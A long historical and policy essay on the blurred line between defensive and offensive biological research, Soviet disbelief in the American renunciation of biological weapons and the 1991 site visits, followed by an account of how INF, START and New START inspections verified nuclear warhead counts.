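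In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, of the US army's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that basic research looks much the same in defensive and offensive programmes, but that the later work differs. Vaccine developers weaken or kill the microbe, while weapons developers try to make it more harmful, produce much more of it and work out how to spread it. He thought the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited the weapons work. Leitenberg found it more revealing to apply this distinction to a whole programme than to individual experiments, but he also found that parts of American biodefence had since moved into work that Huxsoll classed as weapons development.

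The Biological Weapons Convention offers little help in telling defensive research from offensive research, because it does not mention research. A British working paper of 1968 proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation, and a British draft treaty of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but American and Soviet diplomats left research out of the final text. On the day President Nixon renounced biological weapons, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, signed a memorandum that permitted research into their offensive aspects where this was necessary to plan defences. Leitenberg asks how the United States can then decide that another country's research is offensive, and says nobody has given an answer.

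He concluded that no internationally accepted boundary exists between defensive and offensive research. Several veterans of the British, American, Swedish and Russian programmes told him that the best evidence of a defensive purpose is a willingness to show foreign visitors the site and explain the work. He thought intelligence agencies should stay out of biodefence altogether, partly because their involvement guarantees secrecy. The CIA's record supports his view, since a congressional investigation discovered in 1975 that the agency had kept a small store of toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed.

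### Three secret projects

The hardest research to classify is threat assessment, in which scientists study or recreate an attacker's possible weapons to plan against them. Its supporters compare it to testing a bulletproof vest, which requires a bullet. Leitenberg rejects the comparison because bullets already exist and are legal.

On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running three secret projects of this kind.

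| Project | Agency | Work | Enemark's view of its legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | CIA | Rebuilt a small Soviet-designed germ bomb and tested it with harmless substitutes | The most likely breach of the BWC |
| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice, and made harmless bacteria in it | Questionable at best |
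| Jefferson, 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Set out to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal, to test the American vaccine | Closer to permissible |

The official who oversaw biological weapons issues at the National Security Council had not known about two of the projects, and the United States had left all three out of the annual declarations that BWC members make about their biodefence work. Project Jefferson had a fairly strong practical case, since Russia had promised to share a sample of its strain and then refused. But the army's infectious disease institute had earlier decided against repeating the Russian work because doing so might violate the convention.

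The Bush administration said that all three projects were lawful because their purpose was defensive. This argument is stronger for microbes than for bombs. The BWC lets members hold microbes if they can justify the types and quantities for protective or other peaceful purposes, so intent matters. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and makes no exception for defence. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to the object and not to its owner's plans, just as a rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, said that they had never meant to allow delivery devices for defensive purposes, because countries could then have built every part of a weapon in the name of defence.

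Enemark's reading of the clause seems stronger. American officials may still have believed that Clear Vision was legal, since the US law implementing the treaty exempts delivery systems for protective purposes. Some officials objected before the tests, and a State Department lawyer dissented when the government reviewed the project.

Foreign governments said little in public, partly because the attacks of 11 September came a week after the story. Germany and Australia defended the American programme at talks in Geneva, and only Iran and China criticised it, very mildly. European officials were more worried in private. One said the disclosures would make it easier for others to present questionable work as legitimate biodefence.

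China was already suspicious of American biodefence before the disclosures. In April 2001 Long Zhou, an arms control official at its foreign ministry, said that defensive research "can easily be offensive." Chinese military authors claimed that the United States had used its defensive laboratories to keep a hidden capability for biological warfare. One writer at a Chinese military research institute wrote that a Pentagon official had called for offensive biological and chemical weapons, but according to Leitenberg, the interview the writer cited mentioned neither. Chinese diplomats may have believed these reports, even though at least one contained an invented claim.

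### The biological security dilemma

After the attacks of 11 September and the deadly anthrax letters that followed, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Part of the money was for a new centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, that would assess threats through laboratory experiments. In October 2004 Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in biological weapons, argued in *Biological Threat Assessment* that such research creates a "biological security dilemma." Foreign governments cannot reliably judge American intentions, so they react to American capabilities. They may start similar research for fear of falling behind, and some of it may shift from defence to weapons work.

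Tucker also doubted that the research would protect anyone. He thought that terrorists were years away from making modified microbes, and that American scientists trying to guess an enemy's inventions would assume the enemy thought as they did. They would also create dangerous new biological agents that a trusted insider could steal. The stricter laboratory security that the government had introduced to prevent theft made the research more secret and therefore more suspicious.

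The government argued that new vaccines and drugs take years to develop, so the country could not wait for an attack before studying the weapon. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed threat analysis at the Department of Homeland Security, said that the centre would not make microbes more harmful just to see what would happen. He said it might do so if validated information showed that somebody else already had, and that American defences might be vulnerable. Enemark similarly thinks that copying a strain already described in a journal is easier to justify than inventing one.

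Parker's rule is sensible, but a rival would have trouble checking whether the centre followed it, because the information that justifies an experiment will often be secret. In February 2004 the centre's deputy director listed its tasks in words that would not have reassured a rival: "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." The following year the State Department cited published Chinese studies of airborne microbes in a report that accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme. Enemark sees a double standard here, and Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the treaty if Iran had carried out the three secret projects.

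Tucker wanted the United States to list all its biodefence projects, including classified ones, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. He also proposed joint research with allies and perhaps with Russia, so that foreigners would see some of the work firsthand.

### Whether openness should come before defence

In 2011 Kirk Bansak described two cases in which people had misread American biodefence. In Boston, some residents suspected that a new high-security laboratory would do illegal weapons research. Boston University, which was responsible for the laboratory, had been slow to report a possibly lethal exposure, and a National Research Council panel found a federal risk assessment "not sound and credible." In the second case, he said, the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme partly because officials thought American biodefence was a cover for weapons work. Bansak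 argued that politics largely determines whether outsiders see the same research as innocent or sinister, and that more openness could reduce the damage.

Boston is weaker evidence for openness than it first appears. Many residents remained suspicious even though they could question officials at public meetings and sue, which no Soviet official could do.

Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, replied to Bansak in *Trust in the Age of Bioweapons* (2012), an exchange of letters that also included Kelsey Gregg. She agreed that the United States should do more to explain itself, and noted that it had invited foreign visitors to Fort Detrick. But she thought the ability to defend against disease should come first, because any country could already make biological weapons, whatever it thought of American motives, and natural epidemics would come anyway.

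Bansak answered that the United States did not have to choose between biodefence and openness. It had spent $60 billion on biodefence since 2001, while openness mainly required political will. Good defences make biological weapons less useful to an attacker, and openness removes a rival's reason for wanting an arsenal to match a supposed American one. He is probably right about the money, but openness could still show an attacker where a country's defences are weak.

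### Whether suspicion has caused weapons programmes

Tucker and Bansak both feared that suspicion of American research could push other states into making weapons. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, found little evidence that the security dilemma explains past programmes. By their count, about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with no more than ten active at once. Most had fewer than a hundred staff and never produced an effective weapon.

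Nobody knows exactly why most governments started their biological weapons programmes. Poland set one up in the 1930s, perhaps because it suspected the Soviet Union of having one or because it wanted a covert weapon to use against an occupying army. Fear of a rival is easiest to see in the Second World War, when the Allies organised programmes so that they could retaliate if Germany used disease as a weapon. They believed Germany was further ahead than it was. But even in the American case, Cross and Carus think poorly sourced reports about Germany served mainly to justify a programme that influential scientists already wanted.

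Scientists such as Ishii Shiro in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa played a large part in several countries' biological weapons programmes by pressing their governments to start them. These advocates rarely had a clear idea of how the weapons would be useful in war. Other programmes belonged to security services that wanted to assassinate opponents of the regime, a motive unrelated to foreign laboratories.

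Governments' own explanations for their biological weapons programmes are not reliable. In 1995 Iraq claimed that it had developed biological weapons as a deterrent, but UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks. Koblentz notes that states have an incentive to say that others provoked them. A government that admits to a programme will therefore tend to say it acted out of fear, whether or not it did.

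Cross and Carus also see no sign of a new arms race. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of running secret biological weapons programmes, but Cross and Carus know of no country that has started one as a result. Leitenberg predicted in 2004 that the growth of American biodefence would very probably renew other states' interest in biological weapons. More than twenty years later, the number of suspected programmes is historically low.

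This is reasonable evidence against a visible arms race but much weaker evidence against hidden programmes. Western intelligence seems to have had no idea of the scale of Japan's wartime programme and badly underestimated the Soviet one, so a government that took up weapons work out of fear of American laboratories could have kept it secret. Cross and Carus themselves count perceptions of threat, along with domestic politics and bureaucracy, among the main causes of the few large military programmes after 1945. The Soviet programme is the most promising place to look for the effect of suspicion, because several people who worked in it later described what they had believed about the Americans.

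## Why Soviet leaders doubted that the United States had given up biological weapons

In the late 1960s the United States had a large biological weapons programme. Its scientists were studying 22 microbes and had begun to consider what genetic engineering might add. Advisers persuaded President Nixon that the weapons were impractical, and in November 1969 he renounced them and kept only defensive research. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, according to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek's memoir of his work in the Soviet programme. Nixon gave most of the buildings at Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, to the National Cancer Institute. American and foreign journalists watched the army destroy its stocks, though the CIA secretly kept its small store of toxins.

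The Soviet programme was doing badly at the time. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree that reviewed the evidence of American chemical and biological weapons and called for matching preparations. But the work produced little, and by one insider's account the military command considered closing the programme. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and the state banned genetics until 1964.

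In 1970 or early 1971 Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist who advised the Politburo, reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply recent advances in biology to weapons. At the end of 1971, by Leitenberg's account, the Central Committee approved a large expansion of the biological weapons programme. Scientists would use genetic engineering to make microbes that could defeat an enemy's vaccines and antibiotics. A new organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology agency, would do much of the work.

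The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, a few months after approving the expansion of its biological weapons programme. Its diplomats had at first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons but changed their position in 1971. Soviet and American diplomats then removed a British proposal for on-site verification. In January 1973 the Soviet leadership stepped up the weapons work again. By the end of the 1980s the programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including reserve plants that together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

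### What made the announcement hard to believe

Alibek writes that "we didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." He was about nineteen when Nixon made it in 1969 and joined the programme about six years later, so he is probably describing an attitude he learned from his colleagues. They thought the Americans had only hidden the work more carefully.

Soviet leaders doubted the United States partly because they assumed it would act as they would. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein 2012), a set of notes on a talk by Leitenberg, records that the Soviets were completely convinced that the Americans were cheating because they would have cheated in the same position. Their specific suspicion supports this explanation. Soviet officials said that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and private companies, which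 is close to what Moscow did when it set up Biopreparat.

Soviet officers probably misread American publications in the same way. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's Command and General Staff College ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only people of certain ancestries. Zilinskas notes that a similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the state approved of the idea. An American military journal could print a doctor's speculation without anyone in authority having ordered anything. In 1977, while the Soviet programme was itself making antibiotic-resistant plague, two retired Soviet generals wrote that the Pentagon had long sponsored research on "genetic weapons", including a plague strain of that kind. They cited Pentagon budget documents as their source.

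The defensive work that Nixon allowed also looked suspicious to the Soviets. A small army medical institute took over part of the Fort Detrick site and seemed to them to grow more important every year. Its staff included former weapons makers such as Bill Patrick, who had been in charge of weapons development at Fort Detrick. Soviet officials also read in the American press and in records of congressional hearings that prominent Americans thought the CIA was still stockpiling biological agents. The discovery of the toxins in 1975 partly confirmed this. It came too late to influence the Soviet decision of 1971, but it gave later sceptics an example of an American agency disobeying its president.

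In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a team of four through former U.S. biological weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the place much as the army had left it, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because on a tour he could see that weapons work had stopped in those rooms but not whether it had moved elsewhere.

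Soviet secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. The programme was so secret that few officials knew enough to question claims about an American one. The GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which could then ask the Politburo for more money. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

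### The American deception

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army also deliberately fed Moscow misleading information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they had a double agent tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg, who calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish," writes that other parts of the government knew nothing of it until early 1971, when the National Security Council and the CIA found out. The messages stopped by the middle of that year.

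By Wellerstein's account, the operation built on a real American test of a biological agent near Johnston Island in the Pacific, which the Soviets had observed. The FBI and the army tried to convince the Soviets that the test had used a different agent, then added the claim that a vigorous American programme was continuing. Whatever their aim, they were undermining their own president. Intelligence services tend to trust a stolen secret more than a public announcement, because they assume that nobody meant them to see it.

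The timing makes it possible that the deception influenced Soviet decisions, but does not prove it. The false claim that American work had continued after Nixon's order reached Moscow between November 1969 and mid-1971. Ovchinnikov wrote his memorandum during those months, and the Central Committee approved the expansion about half a year after the last message. The deception cannot explain why the Soviet Union had biological weapons, because the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s. It is also not needed to explain the decree of 1967, because the United States did have a large programme then.

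The further push of January 1973 came some eighteen months after the deception ended, but Soviet officials may still have been relying on the old reports. Wellerstein asks how the Americans could have withdrawn them. If the Americans had admitted lying about having a secret programme, Soviet officials would have taken the admission as another attempt to hide it.

The people who have studied the deception most closely disagree about its effect. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a former American intelligence analyst, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. He described how Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general secretly working for the Americans, had helped pass on the false reports, and he drew attention to the Soviet push of January 1973.

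Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Soviet diplomats and senior scientists from the programme, and had found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Those papers are weak evidence about 1971, since officials managing a programme in the late 1980s had little reason to discuss a spy's reports from fifteen years earlier. The interviews are better evidence, but the military officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive.

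The 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas is more cautious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Probably no one can claim more than that, because Soviet officials had many other reasons to doubt Nixon. They kept doubting him for twenty years after the messages stopped, even though their intelligence services never found a site of the supposed American work.

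### Who gained from disbelief

Several powerful people in Moscow stood to lose a lot if the government believed Nixon. General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military side of the biological programme since the 1950s, was defending it against officers who thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's advisers had reached much the same view of the American programme, so his decision to end it may have strengthened Smirnov's opponents. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had lied and had hidden their programme.

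Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after Lysenko. Several scientists who knew him said that he had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain political power and money for research. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that he had done more than anyone else to win approval for the new programme. His argument depended on a warning that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons, which would have been useful to him whether or not he believed it.

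The General Staff had its own reasons to want biological weapons. In the early 1970s it thought that the United States was well ahead in nuclear forces, and a contagious disease might kill Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange. China's army had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969, and many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was the intended target. Both uses would have appealed to Soviet planners even if they had been sure that the United States had given up biological weapons. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that it should go along with the capitalists for a while, keep arming and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. If he meant this, Soviet aims were expansionist.

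The design of the Soviet programme also fits poorly with the idea that the Soviets were answering an American threat. Leitenberg found that the bombers and munitions meant to deliver biological weapons could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska. Alibek disagrees and describes a 1988 meeting about arming long-range missiles with anthrax. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no such system was completed or tested.

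Zilinskas describes distrust of Nixon as an important influence but does not count it among his six reasons for the Soviet decision. His list mentions it only as an argument scientists used to get the Politburo to approve their programme. He also thinks the heads of the KGB and GRU must have known from raw intelligence that the Americans had stopped. Alibek eventually came to a similar conclusion and wrote that the story of a hidden American programme had been necessary to give people like him a sense of urgency.

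But some of the disbelief was probably sincere. In secret briefings, where there was no foreign audience to impress, the Soviet Union also told its own scientists that the United States had not given up biological weapons, and many of them seem to have believed it. The secret increase in anthrax production also suggests that some of the disbelief was sincere. Most likely, a few ambitious men wanted the weapons for their own reasons and easily persuaded colleagues who already distrusted the United States.

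### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

American suspicion of the Soviet Union grew after April 1979, when people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten or handled contaminated meat. This was plausible, since anthrax often spreads that way and had killed 3,500 farm animals in the Soviet Union as recently as 1960. But Sverdlovsk also had a closed army compound that American intelligence suspected of making biological weapons. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention.

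The American evidence was thin. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. CIA analysts thought the victims must have caught anthrax in two different ways, because the deaths had continued for nearly two months. The agency asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its reports. He was sceptical that an accidental release had caused the deaths. He doubted the CIA's sources because he found no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which people catch by eating infected meat.

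In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Sheep and cattle had died further along the same line. Some people had fallen ill about six weeks after breathing in the spores, so a single leak could explain the long series of deaths. The leak came from a plant that mass-produced microbes for weapons, and the Soviet army later moved this work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

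The American government was right about Sverdlovsk, but an impartial scientist could fairly have questioned its reasons. Soviet officials would have exposed the programme if they had opened the compound to support their story, but their refusal alone proved little.

### Defectors and denials

American and British officials learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The two governments protested jointly to Moscow in March 1990. Over the next sixteen months, President George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders up to fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

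The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to handle the Western protests and decided to keep concealing their biological weapons programme. Gorbachev, whose troop cuts had persuaded many Americans that he meant no harm, was thus lying to them about an illegal programme. Leitenberg notes that military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev, and that he was dealing at the time with food shortages, the reunification of Germany and the break-up of the Soviet Union.

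Alibek says he drafted a decree in 1990 to end Biopreparat's offensive work. He thought Pasechnik's defection had left the organisation open to American pressure. When the decree came back in May, someone had added a paragraph ordering Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready to resume production. Alibek used the first part of the decree to have an explosive test chamber dismantled at Stepnogorsk, while a colleague authorised new railway cars that would serve as mobile production plants. Alibek thought the colleague could only have done so if Biopreparat's head, General Yuri Kalinin, had encouraged it.

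### The visits of 1991

In 1990 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to let each other's experts visit suspected biological weapons sites. The Soviet army refused to open its sites, so Biopreparat chose four of its own institutes to show the Americans and British in January 1991. Alibek escorted the visitors and describes in his memoir how he and his colleagues tried to deceive them.

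The hosts wasted as much time as they could with slow bus journeys, long speeches and heavy lunches. Staff at two of the institutes had disinfected the laboratories in advance, but still warned the visitors that anyone who entered might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, the hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor, below the laboratories that worked on smallpox and Ebola.

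At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the guide told a British delegate, Chris Davis, that the light in one room was broken. Davis took out a torch and, after a scuffle over it, saw that explosions had pitted the walls. The guide said workmen had made the marks with hammers while fitting the door. Alibek was annoyed because the staff had prepared a better answer. They were meant to say that they had used explosives there only to test defences against biological attack, which the visitors could not easily have disproved.

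Over dinner, Davis told Alibek that the visitors did not believe anything they had heard. Biopreparat still reported the visit to its superiors as a success, because the visitors could prove nothing.

In December 1991 thirteen Soviet scientists, officers, diplomats and intelligence agents made the return visit. They toured Fort Detrick, the Dugway testing ground in Utah, a former weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a vaccine centre in Pennsylvania. Before the trip, Kalinin told one of them to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons.

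The Soviet team had picked out from satellite photographs a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber. Inside they found a heap of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed that it was salt. In Leningrad that January, a Soviet official had falsely told the Western visitors that a machine left over from Pasechnik's weapons research was for milling salt. Another member of the Soviet team climbed onto a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles, and at Pine Bluff an officer ran to a water tower and climbed to the top.

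Alibek was suspicious at first. At Dugway he saw buildings very like those at Stepnogorsk, but the doors were rusty, the paint was peeling and there were no animals. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet Union had two thousand. At Pine Bluff he found dust on the floor around the old waste tanks, and biologists in the former bomb-filling plant were doing research useful for organ transplants. By then he was convinced that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons.

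Alibek's military colleagues had seen the same sites but were not convinced that the United States had given up biological weapons. One colonel said that the Americans were "not going to give anything away." As on Petrovsky's tour in 1972, a few days at known sites could not rule out work somewhere else. Alibek was also easier to persuade because he had already turned against the Soviet weapons work.

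The delegation wrote a ten-page report. By Alibek's account, Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming the visits had proved that the United States had a weapons programme, and sent both to the Kremlin. The army's biological directorate recommended that Russia's offensive research continue. Alibek resigned, and later in 1992 left for the United States, where he told officials what he knew.

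Historians must use Alibek's memoir with care. Leitenberg has said that what Alibek reports is only partly right. Alibek wrote the book after moving to the United States, when he had good reason to present himself as someone who had seen the truth. His account of the visits is more believable than his accounts of most of the secret meetings in the book, because many American and British officials were there and could have contradicted him. He also admits to much of the lying.

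### Why the inspections stopped

Under American pressure, Yeltsin, now the leader of an independent Russia, publicly admitted to the offensive programme. In April 1992 he banned further offensive work, halved the budget for defensive research and dissolved the army's biological directorate. But he broke his promise to Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, to dismiss the officials who had run the programme. After more scientists defected, Washington and London concluded that the work was still going on in September 1992.

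That month the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow, in which Russia promised to open its military biological facilities to foreign inspectors. American and British teams visited more civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on how to inspect the Russian military institutes. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators deliberately obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996, while Yeltsin ignored repeated appeals from President Clinton. Zilinskas blames the Defence Ministry, which he says undermined Yeltsin's attempt to close the programme.

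Western governments had more success when they offered money. American and European programmes paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry laboratories to civilian work, which gave foreigners regular access to them. Leitenberg considers that access good evidence that the laboratories were doing legitimate research. The scientists there needed the money, whereas the Defence Ministry could fund its own institutes and had secrets to protect.

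When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, Russia's three main military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders, and he said that nobody outside could tell whether they were continuing offensive work. In 2012 Vladimir Putin had included "genetic" weapons in a list of future weapons, and his defence minister had promised to carry out the plan. Zilinskas and Leitenberg saw this as a warning because they thought such weapons would violate the BWC. Some Russian commentators defended the plan by arguing that the United States was already developing such weapons.

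## What nuclear inspections did for trust between Washington and Moscow

In the 1990s, while Russian negotiators were keeping foreigners out of the army's biological institutes, American inspectors regularly visited Russian missile bases to count warheads, and Russian inspectors did the same in the United States. The visits began under the INF Treaty of 1987 and continued, with one gap of about sixteen months, until the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Relations were good for some of that time and very bad for the rest, so the record gives a fair idea of what inspections can and cannot do.

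### How the three treaties worked

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because one missile discovered after the deadline proves a breach. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and came back at short notice to confirm that the bases were still empty. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

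Factories were harder to inspect. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar-looking first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Both countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Up to six times a year, American officials could ask the Soviet Union to open the shed roofs at a base for mobile long-range missiles so that a satellite could photograph the inside.

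START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that. New START, which took effect in 2011, instead counted the actual number on each missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes this change as a significant improvement.

| | INF Treaty | START | New START |
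|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Main limit for each side | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 20, falling to 10; none after 2001 | Up to 28 | Up to 18 |

New START also capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in service. Both countries had met the limits by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress.

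Several kinds of checking supported one another. Twice a year, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Every missile and bomber had a serial number, called a "unique identifier", that inspectors could read. Each country reported when it moved a missile between declared sites, and gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. To hide an extra missile, a country therefore had to keep it out of sight of satellites and away from every declared base, where an inspector might find a serial number that was not on the list.

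Under New START, each side could make ten visits a year to operating bases and eight to places such as storage depots and test ranges. An operating-base visit combined two jobs that START had treated as separate inspections, so the Congressional Research Service considers the 18 visits roughly equal to START's 28. Both countries used all 18 in the treaty's first year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, which means they had used nearly the whole quota until the pandemic.

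### Inside a warhead inspection

An American team that flew to Russia had four hours after landing to name the base it wanted to see. Within another hour, the base had to stop moving anything the team might want to count. Crews could not take missiles off the site, open closed silo doors or start work on any missile's warheads. Russian officers told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to examine. The officers did not know in advance which missile the team would choose, so it was risky to lie about any of them.

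The *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the treaty's rulebook, set out the next steps. If the team chose a silo, it used a satellite receiver to check the silo's position against the coordinates Russia had declared, so that the escorts could not substitute another one. The inspectors watched the door open, normally from within 50 metres, and kept the mouth of the silo in view until the crew had removed the missile's front section, which holds the warheads. The escorts also had to satisfy the inspectors that no vehicle arriving or leaving contained a warhead.

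The crew then prepared the front section out of sight and covered each warhead to hide details that might reveal something about its design. Inspectors could examine the covers beforehand. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away, count the covered warheads and compare the total with the briefing. Afterwards the inspectors searched the crew's work area in case a warhead had been left there.

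Some missiles also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. The hosts could prove that an object was non-nuclear with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. An escort first measured the natural background at least 50 metres away. The rules set the limit at the average background count plus four times its square root. If the background was 100, the limit was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140, and an object reading 140 or less officially counted as non-nuclear. Random counts of this kind usually vary by about their square root, so a non-nuclear object would almost never exceed the limit by chance. When the hosts supplied the detector, the inspectors could partly take it apart in advance and seal its case.

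Even the covers on missiles caused arguments. Under START, the two governments agreed on extra measurements and seals to confirm that the cover Russia used on SS-25 missiles sat on the missile just as it had during an earlier demonstration. The U.S. Department of Defense published the text of the agreement.

Ten inspections a year could check only part of a country's arsenal, but large-scale cheating would probably have been caught. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and each inspection checked one missile at random. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, in the first year and about 4 per cent over three years. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in fifty, inspectors would have had just an 18 per cent chance of finding one in a year, but so small a breach would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals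 of more than a thousand warheads each. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the negotiations, told senators in 2010 that both sides would know the other could uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. He expected this to deter cheating.

### What remained uncounted

Missiles are fairly easy to count because they are large and expensive, come from a few factories and have to sit in silos, on submarines or on special trucks. Warheads are harder to count because, without their missiles, they are small enough to keep in an ordinary bunker. New START did not count warheads in storage, and it did not cover Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons. It tracked spare missiles but did not limit them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty's cap of 800 launchers and heavy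 bombers was meant to reduce the danger from spare missiles, because a country cannot quickly fire a stored missile without a launcher.

The inspectors learned little about warhead designs, because covers hid the warheads, and they could not verify the other side's intentions. American inspectors could confirm that a Russian missile carried three warheads, for example, but not whether Moscow planned to add more after the treaty expired.

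### Openness and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers an explanation for why governments accept inspections for some weapons but refuse them for most. Monitoring has to reveal enough to convince a rival that the state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces. The paper's formal model shows that if inspections revealed nothing useful beyond whether each state was complying, two states could always find an acceptable agreement. They would not have to trust each other, since each would notice the other's cheating in time to respond.

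An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 4 if its rival catches it. It will keep the agreement if the chance of being caught is at least 60 per cent. If inspectors detect all cheating at the sites they can enter, they need access to at least 60 per cent of the sites. Suppose also that the rival gets 5 from keeping the agreement. Attacking would bring it 1 if it knew nothing about the state's defences, rising steadily to 6 if it had seen every site. The rival will prefer the agreement as long as it has seen no more than 80 per cent of the sites. An agreement giving inspectors access to between 60 and 80 per cent of the sites would therefore work.

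But suppose the sites also contain other military secrets, so that a rival who had seen everything could gain 11 by attacking. The state could then safely open only 40 per cent of its sites. Its rival would still need to see 60 per cent, so no level of access would satisfy both, even if neither intended to cheat.

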